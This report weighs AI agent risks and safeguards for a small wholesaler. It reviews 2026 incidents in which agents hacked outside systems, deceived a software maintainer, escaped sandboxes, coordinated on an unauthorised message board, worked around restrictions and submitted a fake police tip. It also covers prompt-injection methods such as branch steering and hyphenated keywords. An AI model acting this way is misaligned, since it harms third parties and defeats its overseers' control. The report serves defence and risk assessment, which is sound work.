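OpenAI's case was the largest. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers six days at the company. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board. More than half of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.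 Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible.

Only a few per cent of all the agents took part, but more than 90% of the 533 on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. Testing agents one at a time would not have predicted this, because each agent's behaviour depended on what the others were doing. Anthropic's card warns that an attacker can also cause many failures at once, by sending the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromising every agent that summarises it. A firm that runs many copies of one agent should therefore expect some years with no failures and others with many at once.

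Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which involved Claude models gaining unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In what Anthropic judged the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, the model's harmful code ran on 15 outside systems. In the third, the model stopped on its own after concluding that its target was real. When Anthropic re-ran that model from various points in the transcript, it usually carried on attacking, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

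The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a higher rate in a much smaller sample. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one exercise with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took actions outside the exercise against real people or organisations, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer. Nine of those runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth was among the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had no such runs in a combined 44, which gives an upper limit of about 7% on their pooled rate by the rule of three.

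AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but that doesn't mean *L* was zero. A maintainer spotted and rejected the malicious code, and AISI says that in several cases human vigilance only narrowly prevented harm. A risk estimate should therefore treat the maintainer as a safeguard with a failure rate. The wholesaler should treat its near misses the same way, by estimating how often the clerk who caught the odd payment would have missed it.

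### How far the incidents apply to ordinary agents

Nine in 43 would be the wrong rate to use in the mail assistant's unprompted line. ICAEW relays two reasons from AISI: the models ran in configurations that nobody can buy, and they had open access to the internet, which a business should restrict. The models were also working on hacking exercises, whereas the mail assistant answers questions about deliveries. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely it is elsewhere.

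Estimating the risk as zero would also be wrong. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created AISI's exercise and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be hurt. They found similar results in other companies' models. These results suggest that mistaking real systems for part of a simulation does not fully explain the harm the models did. AISI (2026) also stresses that its findings matter beyond testing, because people increasingly leave models to do long tasks without supervision.

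In many of OpenAI's runs and a number of AISI's, a mistake in the set-up led the agent to believe that its task had no legitimate solution, though some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed. The wholesaler's mail assistant might face a similar situation if an invoice matches no order and the supplier keeps demanding payment. If the firm can test only a few hundred tasks for unprompted harm, it should probably include plenty like this.

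A little evidence comes from more ordinary work. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, usually to finish the user's task. That would be fewer than 20 cases a year for the mail assistant if each task took one completion, but a task can take many. The figure also leaves out plain mistakes, such as a duplicate payment, which are probably much more common. The firm's own records of corrected errors would be a better guide.

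Mythos 5 also shows why the risks of attacks and unprompted harm should be estimated separately. In June it had the best prompt-injection result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, but in July it was responsible for 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions AISI catalogued. A firm that used the June result as a general safety score would have badly underestimated the risk of unprompted harm.

### Incident counts without a denominator

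An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the number of occasions on which one could have happened. For AI agents, nobody has a reliable count of those occasions. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500. Anthropic then found a fourth incident in transcripts that its original search had missed, and widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts without finding any others as serious. Seven runs out of 481 million is about one in 69 million. Yet when Anthropic simulated the situation that Mythos 5 had faced, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

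These figures differ so much because they measure different things. Most of the 481 million transcripts came from work in which the model had little opportunity to attack anyone, while the simulation gave it an opportunity every time. The owner of a new deployment needs to know how often the agent will have such an opportunity, which none of the three figures measures.

The number of incidents is also uncertain, because it depends on who has looked. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and found incidents dating back to April. A fourth incident dated from January. Anthropic reached two of the first three victims, and neither had noticed. The International Bar Association notes that Meta also disclosed its incident only after OpenAI's announcement. A company that never searches its logs will report no incidents and will look safer than one that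 searches thoroughly. The number also depends on the unit of counting, since AISI's test could count as 19 actions, ten runs or one incident.

According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, and has documented dozens more across all the major developers. Systematic logging would improve the count, but calculating a rate would also require companies to publish how many comparable runs went well.

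The wholesaler is better placed than the public to estimate this risk, because it can count its own exposures. It knows how many tasks the assistant does, and it can log every hostile message it finds, including the ones the assistant ignored. That log is most likely to miss attacks that worked without anyone noticing, so the firm should also check its payments against suppliers' statements every month.

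## What sandboxing and human approval prevent and cost

A sandbox works the same way whether or not anyone has hijacked the agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check stopped it. A sandbox that blocked network access to the code-sharing site would also have stopped it, even if a hostile email had suggested the idea.

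### Five levels of isolation

In the simplest sandbox, the operating system limits which folders the agent can read or change and which network addresses it can contact. Both limits are needed because without network limits, the agent can send out anything it can read, and without file limits, it may be able to rewrite the files that set the network limits. A sandbox also doesn't restrict tools that run outside it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands doesn't cover its built-in file tools or its connectors to other software, which run directly on the user's machine.

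A container gives the agent its own view of the file system and network, so it can't normally see the rest of the machine. But containers share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program relies on for files, memory and network connections. In *AI agent sandboxing in 2026*, manveerc writes that a kernel flaw can let one container compromise all the others. He or she considers containers sufficient for trusted code that a firm wrote itself, but not for anything a language model generates. That rule is probably too strict for an agent that never runs code, because such an agent has few ways to attack the kernel.

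An intermediate kernel, such as gVisor, closes much of that gap. gVisor handles the agent's requests itself, so the agent's software never calls the real kernel directly. It doesn't imitate Linux perfectly, so some Linux software doesn't work. gVisor's *Performance Guide* reports that ordinary memory access is no slower, and that the slowdown for other operations depends on how gVisor intercepts them. An agent doing a long calculation should hardly slow down, but one that opens thousands of small files might.

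A lightweight virtual machine gives each agent its own kernel on simulated hardware. An attacker would have to break both the kernel and the simulation to reach anything else. The Code, a newsletter for programmers, timed one such product in August 2026. A small sandbox took 610 milliseconds to start, about four times the 150 milliseconds claimed for the underlying technology, because a usable sandbox also has to load a file system, a programming language and a network connection. A larger one took 2.3 seconds to start and about ten more to open a browser.

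If the wholesaler's mail assistant started a small sandbox for each of its 200 daily emails, start-up would take about two minutes a day in total, or about 41 minutes with the larger sandbox and a browser. Suppliers don't expect a reply within seconds, so neither delay should affect the wholesaler's decision. Start-up time matters more for a coding agent whose user is watching the screen.

A disconnected machine has no route to the outside, so it has to run its model locally. An agent on it can still damage the data stored there, and people still carry its results elsewhere. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets a slightly weaker default for outside firms that test its models' hacking abilities. Their sandboxes may connect only to the model, and the access keys stay outside the sandbox. Isolating a sandbox with software is less secure than physically disconnecting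 the machine. Anthropic notes that OpenAI's models used an unknown vulnerability to escape from a sandbox isolated by software.

The start-up ranges in this table, except for the disconnected machine, come from *Agent Sandboxing*, an online guide. The other columns are judgements, because failure rates are much harder to find than start-up times and depend heavily on the agent's tasks.

| Level | Start-up | Running speed | Engineering | Tasks likely to fail |
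|---|---|---|---|---|
| File and network rules | Under 10 ms | Near normal | Keeping the lists up to date | Those that need an unlisted file or site |
| Container | Under 100 ms | Near normal | Packaging the agent's software | Those that need software left out of the package |
| Intermediate kernel | Under 100 ms | Slower for some file and network work | Packaging and compatibility tests | Those that use unsupported software |
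| Lightweight virtual machine | 100–500 ms | Slightly slower | Maintaining a separate system for each agent | Those that need the host's files or devices |
| Disconnected machine | Depends on the hardware | Depends on the hardware | Running a model locally | Anything that needs email or the web |

Engineering is likely to cost a small firm more than computing does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. The wholesaler could need an hour's work every time a courier moves its tracking page. Large companies can spend far more. In April 2026, before it knew about the summer's break-ins, Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. The work included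 blocking outgoing traffic from Anthropic's computing clusters by default, but much of it was unrelated to sandboxing.

### The access that the task needs

The mail assistant has to send email, so any sandbox that lets it work also lets it email the customer list to a stranger. Anthropic's documentation warns that an agent with any network access can leak whatever it can read, and that an agent that can edit a project can damage it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) describes failures along permitted network routes in Anthropic's own products, which led the company to revise its designs. Anthropic still argues for hard limits on files, networks and programs rather than relying only on approval requests or the model's own safeguards.

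The owner can narrow the permitted route. In the web version of Claude Code, the credentials for a user's code repository stay outside the sandbox, and a separate program checks where the agent is sending code before passing it on. The wholesaler could likewise keep its bank login in a small program outside the sandbox. That program would enforce the check on bank accounts and a daily cap, and the agent couldn't edit the program.

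Without that program, even a very good sandbox would hardly reduce the estimated loss of £75,000 to £300,000 a year from attacks on the mail assistant, because the payments and customer details leave by permitted routes. The sandbox mainly protects against risks the wholesaler hasn't yet included in its estimate, such as an infected attachment that takes over the agent's machine and spreads to the firm's accounts system. The firm should add these risks to the estimate before deciding what a stronger sandbox is worth.

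### How carefully people approve

Unlike a sandbox, a person can judge whether a permitted action makes sense, but only if they are paying attention. Anthropic published the most detailed figures on how well people do this in August 2026, when it replaced most approval requests in Claude Code with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people judge actions badly.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests. This isn't alarming on its own, because most requests are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently read some of what they are shown, though people also reject plans for reasons of taste. Many have arranged to see fewer requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically approved some shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks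 bypassed.

To measure attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

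Developers may be more careful with their own files than paid testers are with a stranger's, so 13.6% could be too low for real work. The decline during a session is more convincing. Fatigue is the simpler explanation for it, though part of it might come from testers who click quickly and so see more requests.

Suppose the wholesaler's clerk performed like these testers. An attacker who has hijacked the mail assistant tries to send 20 payments of £5,000 each, and the firm stops the agent as soon as the clerk refuses one. A clerk who spots 17% of bad payments would let through about five on average, worth £24,000. A tired clerk who spots 5% would let through about 12, worth £61,000. Both figures are probably too low because they assume that each check is independent, whereas someone who has just approved a payment to an unfamiliar account will probably approve the next one too.

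Sandboxing can reduce approval fatigue by removing requests that don't need a person. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that permission requests fell by 84% in internal testing, because commands that stay inside the sandbox can run without approval. The figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented, or whether people read the remaining requests more carefully.

A sandbox is unlikely to give the wholesaler a similar drop in approval requests, because every payment crosses the sandbox's boundary. The program that holds the bank login could achieve that drop by automatically paying invoices that match both an order and an account on file. If one invoice in ten doesn't match, the clerk reviews four payments a day instead of 40. The annual cost of approval falls from £10,000 to £1,000, and the clerk has more time for the invoices that look odd.

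### Replacing the person with a classifier

Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier to judge each action before it runs. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding their refusals would have raised the total to just 943. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they should have caught about 16 of those 116. For routine coding commands, a person who approves every step adds very little protection once the classifier is in place.

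Results from real use point in the same direction. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users presumably chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

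The classifier uses a little extra computing for each action and sometimes interrupts work. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one blocked action, although some of those blocks will have been correct. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The wholesaler should have people review unusual payments too, since a classifier that detects a destructive shell command may have no record that a supplier changed banks last week.

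### When nobody checks the boundary

In the break-ins that Anthropic reported in July 2026, its models could reach the internet without escaping from anything, because an outside firm's test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration itself. Such a mistake can go unnoticed for months. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company didn't find the January incident until August. AISI's case was different because it had deliberately switched internet access on. Anthropic notes that this was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

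Telling an agent something false about its sandbox can make it more dangerous. Anthropic's models had been told that they had no internet access, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still makes sense even if a misconfigured network gives the agent access.

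Anthropic also asks testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation. Before a series of runs, they should have the model look for a way out, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also confirm that the task has a solution. During the run, a monitor should end the run if the agent goes out of bounds. When Anthropic searched its own recent evaluations, it found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, though none led to a compromise outside.

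These checks take little time compared with the disruption of discovering the problem late. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August. The wholesaler can do a basic check in a minute by trying to open an unlisted website from inside the sandbox. It should repeat this whenever someone changes the settings.

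### Anthropic's October suspension

In October 2026, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its August rules had covered only cyber evaluations and allowed exceptions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the cases that led to the change. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its page-fetching tool and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, identifies one submission as an invented police tip.

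Although Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins, it stopped testing its agents on the live web. Testers can use saved or simulated websites instead, but a saved page doesn't change, and it won't include a demand for a fee unless someone adds one. A model that behaves well on copies may behave differently on live sites. The loss is greatest for search and computer use, the skills that most need testing. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Syzov, 2026, in Ukrainian) reports that Anthropic still considers its alignment training insufficient for both.

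Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) also reports that the suspension was meant to last until Anthropic could be confident of controlling its agents. The company had found the new cases in a review that began in July, so it hadn't reliably been catching this behaviour as it happened.

The better argument for the suspension is that Anthropic couldn't be sure how many such actions it was missing, and the risk fell on website owners who had never agreed to take part in a test. Judged only by the harm already done, the suspension looks disproportionate, because Anthropic gave up a whole class of tests to prevent incidents that had hurt hardly anyone. Once live monitoring can reliably stop a run, it should provide most of the same protection while allowing more testing. Until then a pause is reasonable, but a permanent ban would be harder to defend, because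 customers use these agents on the live web and would become the first to find out how a new model behaves there.

### Choosing for the two agents

The summariser needs only file and network rules that give it read-only access to the documents and a connection to its model. If someone lets it write and run code, perhaps to analyse spreadsheets, the wholesaler should move it to a lightweight virtual machine. The wholesaler should also check how its staff view the summaries. If their screens load images automatically, a hostile document could make the summariser put confidential text into an image's web address. The employee's browser, which the sandbox's network rules don't cover, would then send that text out.

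The mail assistant opens attachments from strangers, and a malicious file can attack the program that opens it before the model reads it. A lightweight virtual machine is therefore a sensible choice, with the bank login kept outside it. The wholesaler can probably buy one ready-made. *Sandboxing and AI* (Kingscote, 2026), a security engineer's guide, suggests that ready-made sandboxes may be enough for coding agents on a developer's own machine, while cyber evaluations need several layers of protection, preferably ones the owner has built. The mail assistant is much closer to the coding agents.

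Before and after the change, the firm should measure the share of legitimate tasks the assistant finishes correctly. If many attachments no longer open, a container may be the better compromise. If the logs show the assistant repeatedly trying to reach unlisted addresses, the firm should take away its access to payments until someone finds out why.

The wholesaler can test its clerk the way Anthropic tested coders. Once a week, someone adds a fake invoice to the approval queue, with payment disabled, and records whether the clerk refuses it. If the clerk misses several in the first two months, the wholesaler should lower the payment limit or send the clerk fewer invoices.

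## What dual-model quarantine and filters prevent and cost

A sandbox can't distinguish a genuine payment from a fraudulent one, and a tired clerk often can't either. Dual-model quarantine acts earlier, by keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. A filter removes suspicious text and lets a single model read the rest. Quarantine protects better but makes the agent worse at its job, while a good filter has little effect on the agent's performance but sometimes fails.

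### One request through two models

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed the quarantine, which uses two models and a controller made of ordinary software. Suppose an employee tells the assistant to "send Bob the file he asked for in his last email".

1. The planning model reads the employee's request and nothing else. It asks the controller for Bob's last email.
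2. The controller fetches the email, stores it under the label $VAR1, and tells the planning model only that $VAR1 now exists.
3. The planning model asks for the file name and Bob's address from $VAR1. The controller passes the email to the quarantined model, which has no tools, and stores its answers as $VAR2 and $VAR3.
4. The planning model tells the controller to send file $VAR2 to address $VAR3.
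5. The controller swaps the labels for the real values and sends the file.

If the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the quarantined model may try to follow it but will fail, because only the planning model can send anything, and it never receives the instruction.

Willison allows one exception. The planning model may see an answer that the controller has checked against a fixed list, such as "invoice", "complaint" or "other". The wholesaler's mail assistant would depend on this exception, because no employee writes a request for each email. An engineer would have to write a plan for each kind of email in advance, and the quarantined model would classify each email. A hostile email could then influence which plan runs, but couldn't add a step to it.

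Willison himself called the design "pretty bad". It is harder to build than an ordinary assistant and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planning model wastes the whole effort.

### When the address belongs to the attacker

An attack can get past this design even if nobody makes that mistake. Suppose an attacker plants a line in the email thread that gives a false address for Bob. The quarantined model extracts that address, the controller stores it as $VAR3, and the file goes to the attacker, even though the planning model was right to plan on sending the file to $VAR3.

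Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed this out in 2025 and built a system called CaMeL to deal with it. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, CaMeL's planning model turns the request into a short program. For Bob's file it might look like this:

```
message  = latest_email(sender="Bob")
filename = quarantined("Which file does this ask for?", message)
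address  = quarantined("Where should the file go?", message)
send(to=address, attachment=open_file(filename))
```

A special interpreter runs the program and labels every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the labels as recording where a value came from and who may read it. Here `address` inherits the label of `message`, which marks it as coming from outside. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might allow a file to go only to an address the firm already trusts, and otherwise have the interpreter ask the user. The interpreter can also catch an attacker who leaves Bob's address alone but changes the file name to the customer list, because Bob isn't among the people who may read that file.

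*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) used computer-checked proofs to compare the two designs on an example with private notes. Without labels, an injected instruction can make the quarantined model quote the notes in a reply, which the plan then sends. With labels, the check stops that reply whatever the quarantined model writes. An attacker may still learn something about the notes from the full text of a refused request, but learns nothing from the name of the refused tool.

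The protection depends on the policies, which someone has to write and keep up to date. The planning model also has to write code for results it hasn't seen, so an engineer must describe in advance what every tool returns. Better privacy partly offsets this work. The quarantined model's task is easier, so a small model on the firm's own machine can do it, and the company that supplies the planning model never sees the emails. Under HSE's method, the wholesaler should subtract that gain from the cost.

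### The AgentDojo results

Most research on these designs uses AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office, a Slack workspace, a bank account and a travel service. Testers plant hostile instructions in the material the agent reads. Typically, they disguise the instructions as an important message from the user telling the agent to do something else first, such as send a link to a colleague. The benchmark records whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

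In *AgentDojo* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o finished 69% of the ordinary tasks without any safeguard, and 48% of attacks on it succeeded. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) cites published figures showing that with CaMeL it finished about 54%, and no attack succeeded. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by CaMeL's developers Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, reports that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) and 2.7 times as many output tokens on a median task. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) reports that CaMeL completes more of the tasks securely, 67–77%.

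Comparisons between papers are rough. Without a safeguard, 35% of attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in tests by Das and colleagues, and 58% did in tests by Bhagwatkar and colleagues. Comparing results with and without a safeguard in the same paper is more reliable.

Newer models have changed both sides of the comparison. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) split AgentDojo's tools among small teams of agents and tested five models, with 949 attacked runs for each model and set-up. They switched off CaMeL's policies, so the table shows the effect of isolating the planning model.

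| Model | Tasks finished, no safeguard | Tasks finished, CaMeL | Attacks succeeding, no safeguard | Attacks succeeding, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

(Fable 5's task figures leave out 52 tasks that it refused, perhaps because the benchmark looks like an attack.)

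CaMeL improved security most for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also reduced their task completion the most. It lowered GPT-5.5's task completion by 13 points with no measured gain in security. The quarantine may still improve GPT-5.5's security, because the benchmark replays fixed attacks built from only 35 attacker goals, so its 949 runs are equivalent to far fewer independent trials. But an owner who switches to a newer model should expect the quarantine to prevent less than the 2025 results suggest.

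The loss in performance also depends on the task. On a second benchmark, on managing industrial equipment, GPT-5.5 lost 5 points and Fable 5 lost 21. Most failures happened because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data and couldn't add a step it later needed. In other cases, one agent couldn't find the requested records and returned similar ones, and the plan continued with those. For the wholesaler, that could mean answering a question about March's order with details of April's.

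If the mail assistant lost 13 points, staff would have to handle about 27 more emails a day. It would probably lose less, because an engineer can test a dozen fixed plans on old emails and repair the ones that fail.

### The price of the policies

Switching the policies on reduces task completion much more. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. GPT-5.2 finished 67% of them with the policies off and 37.5% with them on. MiMo-v2.5, another recent model, fell from 71% to the same 37.5%. *SecureClaw* (2026) found an even lower rate across the whole benchmark, with CaMeL finishing 29 of 97 tasks and blocking all 629 attacks. SecureClaw's own design finished 59 tasks. The figure for CaMeL may be too low, because SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL to their test and were comparing it with their own product.

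The policies added little security in these tests. With them off, attackers succeeded in only five of the 622 attacked runs that Garby and colleagues completed and scored for security, and turning them on cut the successes to zero. Isolation provides most of the protection because many attacks need an action that no sensible plan for the user's task would contain. Garby and colleagues put 97 of their 144 combinations of task and attack in that class. For example, an injected instruction can't trigger a payment if the user only asked for a summary of recent transactions.

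Garby and colleagues also built an agent called Randori that keeps its checks on and loses much less performance. It first tests each plan in a simulated world, so it can fix errors without learning anything from hostile text. Its planning model can also declare in advance that the plan may act on a particular piece of untrusted data. With GPT-5.2, Randori finished 75% of the tasks. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs that were attacked.

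Both of those successes involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. No labeling system can solve this, because the user did ask the agent to make whatever payment the file described. When Garby and colleagues stopped the agent from approving untrusted data, they blocked the attack but also made the task impossible.

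Paying invoices that arrive by email is almost exactly this task. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' example policies forbids a payment if the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted text, which would block payment of every invoice the mail assistant receives. The wholesaler would need a different policy, such as paying only accounts on file and only amounts that match an order. But its payment software can apply that rule without a quarantine. The quarantine would then be useful mainly for stopping a hostile email from making the assistant send customers' details to a stranger.

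### Errors in the interpreter, and earlier checks

A quarantine is only as reliable as the software that tracks the labels. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL labels a variable when the program changes it, but can miss what an unchanged variable reveals. Suppose a program sets `rich` to true, then sets it to false if the account balance is below some threshold. If the balance is high, the second step never runs, so `rich` keeps its harmless label, and an email that depends on it reveals that the balance is high. They also found that CaMeL could leak a secret one bit at a time when it retries failed programs. Their own interpreter has machine-checked proofs that rule out this kind of error. A small firm that builds its own label tracker will probably make similar mistakes and is unlikely to find them.

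CaMeLoT, the extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before any of it runs. Suppose a policy forbids disconnecting a computer from the network without approval, and the plan omits the request for approval. CaMeL would detect this only at the last step, after running all the earlier ones. CaMeLoT rejects the plan at the start and sends the planning model a description of the problem so it can try again. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. It also can't check some facts, such as who may read a particular file, until the program runs.

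### Teams of agents and agents that use screens

The protection can fail when one quarantined agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of three agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants from a database where they had planted an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents handled the planted text as data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the third, which read the whole request as instructions from its user and emailed the outsider. A Reader that summarises emails for an Orchestrator has the same weakness, but here every agent had its own quarantine.

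The remedy is to send instructions and data between agents separately. In the AgentDojo tests, this stopped the few attacks that still worked against CaMeL, but GPT-5.5's task completion fell from 73% to 66%. A firm that can do the job with one agent avoids the problem.

Agents that look at a screen and click are harder to quarantine, because the planning model can't see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write one long program with a branch for each thing that might appear. The average plan had 41 tool calls, compared with five for AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that counts a task as finished if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt the figure was 28%, which is too low for most businesses.

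One version of the safeguard that Foerster and colleagues tested used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. Another version, adapted from FIDES, a Microsoft design that consults the planning model again before every step, raised the overhead to 29.6 times. Neither version stopped what they call branch steering, in which the attacker chooses which of the plan's existing branches the agent follows. When they hid a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, the agent followed its routine for closing such notices and clicked through to the attacker's site.

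### Six ways to restrict an agent

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) lists the quarantine as one of six designs. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What it stops | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
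| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Results steering the agent | Misuse a listed action, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | Extra tool calls | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | One document affecting how the agent treats another | Get the hostile document itself misjudged |
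| Dual model | The planning model handles outside text only through labels | Outside text reaching the planning model | Corrupt an extracted value or a drafted reply |
| Code then execute | The model writes a full program first, as in CaMeL | Steps that the program doesn't contain | Corrupt values that no policy checks |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Hostile text in the request shaping the answer | Plant text in the data that the model still reads |

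Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect the dual-model design to make an email and calendar assistant, one of their examples, only slightly less useful in most cases, because a stranger's email shouldn't determine what the assistant does next. The benchmark results look worse, but the benchmarks include many tasks that depend on what the agent finds along the way.

The map-reduce pattern suits the summariser and is much cheaper than a full quarantine. A separate model call could judge whether each document is relevant, so a hostile PDF couldn't make the summariser search other files. But the answers have to be very restricted. In his post on the paper, also called *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025), Willison doubts that even a 30-character limit on names is safe, since an attacker might fit a persuasive command into the name.

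### Filters and resistant models

The simplest filter looks for an attack and stops the agent when it suspects one. Das and colleagues tested a leading detector of this type with GPT-4o. It blocked every attack but cut task completion from 69% to 7%.

Their own filter, CommandSans, deletes only the words that look like instructions to an AI and passes on the rest. It is a small model that can label words but can't follow instructions, which makes it hard to hijack. The better of its two versions had these results on AgentDojo:

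| Model | Attacks succeeding, no filter | Attacks succeeding, CommandSans | Tasks finished, no filter | Tasks finished, CommandSans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.7% | 3.5% | 69.1% | 77.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 0.7% | 88.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 0.8% | 79.4% | 74.2% |

With only 97 tasks, the changes in task completion could easily be due to chance. The filter did much worse on questions about computer code, where it removed the hostile instruction but left the hostile code in place.

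Das and colleagues also invited experts to attack a simple email agent, which is closer to the wholesaler's case. The experts could read the agent's source code and see which words the filter had deleted. Their success rate was 34% without the filter and 2.8% with it. Some got through by putting hyphens inside key words, and Das and colleagues fixed this by retraining the filter. One expert disguised the instruction as a third party's compliance rules, and Das and colleagues have no fix for that.

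Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a general language model as a filter that reads the user's task and each tool's output and removes anything suspicious. On AgentDojo, attack success fell from 58% to zero and task completion fell from 83% to 74%. They took this as evidence that the benchmark's attacks are too weak, rather than that their filter is perfect. On another benchmark, 16% of attacks still succeeded. Adding a second filter to strip private details from what the agent sends out lowered task completion to 58%, even though the first had already cut attack success to zero. HSE warns against adding redundant safeguards like this, which it calls "belt and braces".

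Developers can also train the model to resist attacks. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), extra training cut the attack success rate of a small Llama model from 4.2% to 0.9% on AgentDojo's easiest tasks, and a further round cut it to zero. The developer pays for this training, and the wholesaler benefits by choosing a resistant model.

Filters and training work less well against attackers who study them and adapt than against fixed tests. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that large-scale adaptive testing has broken every frontier model it covered.

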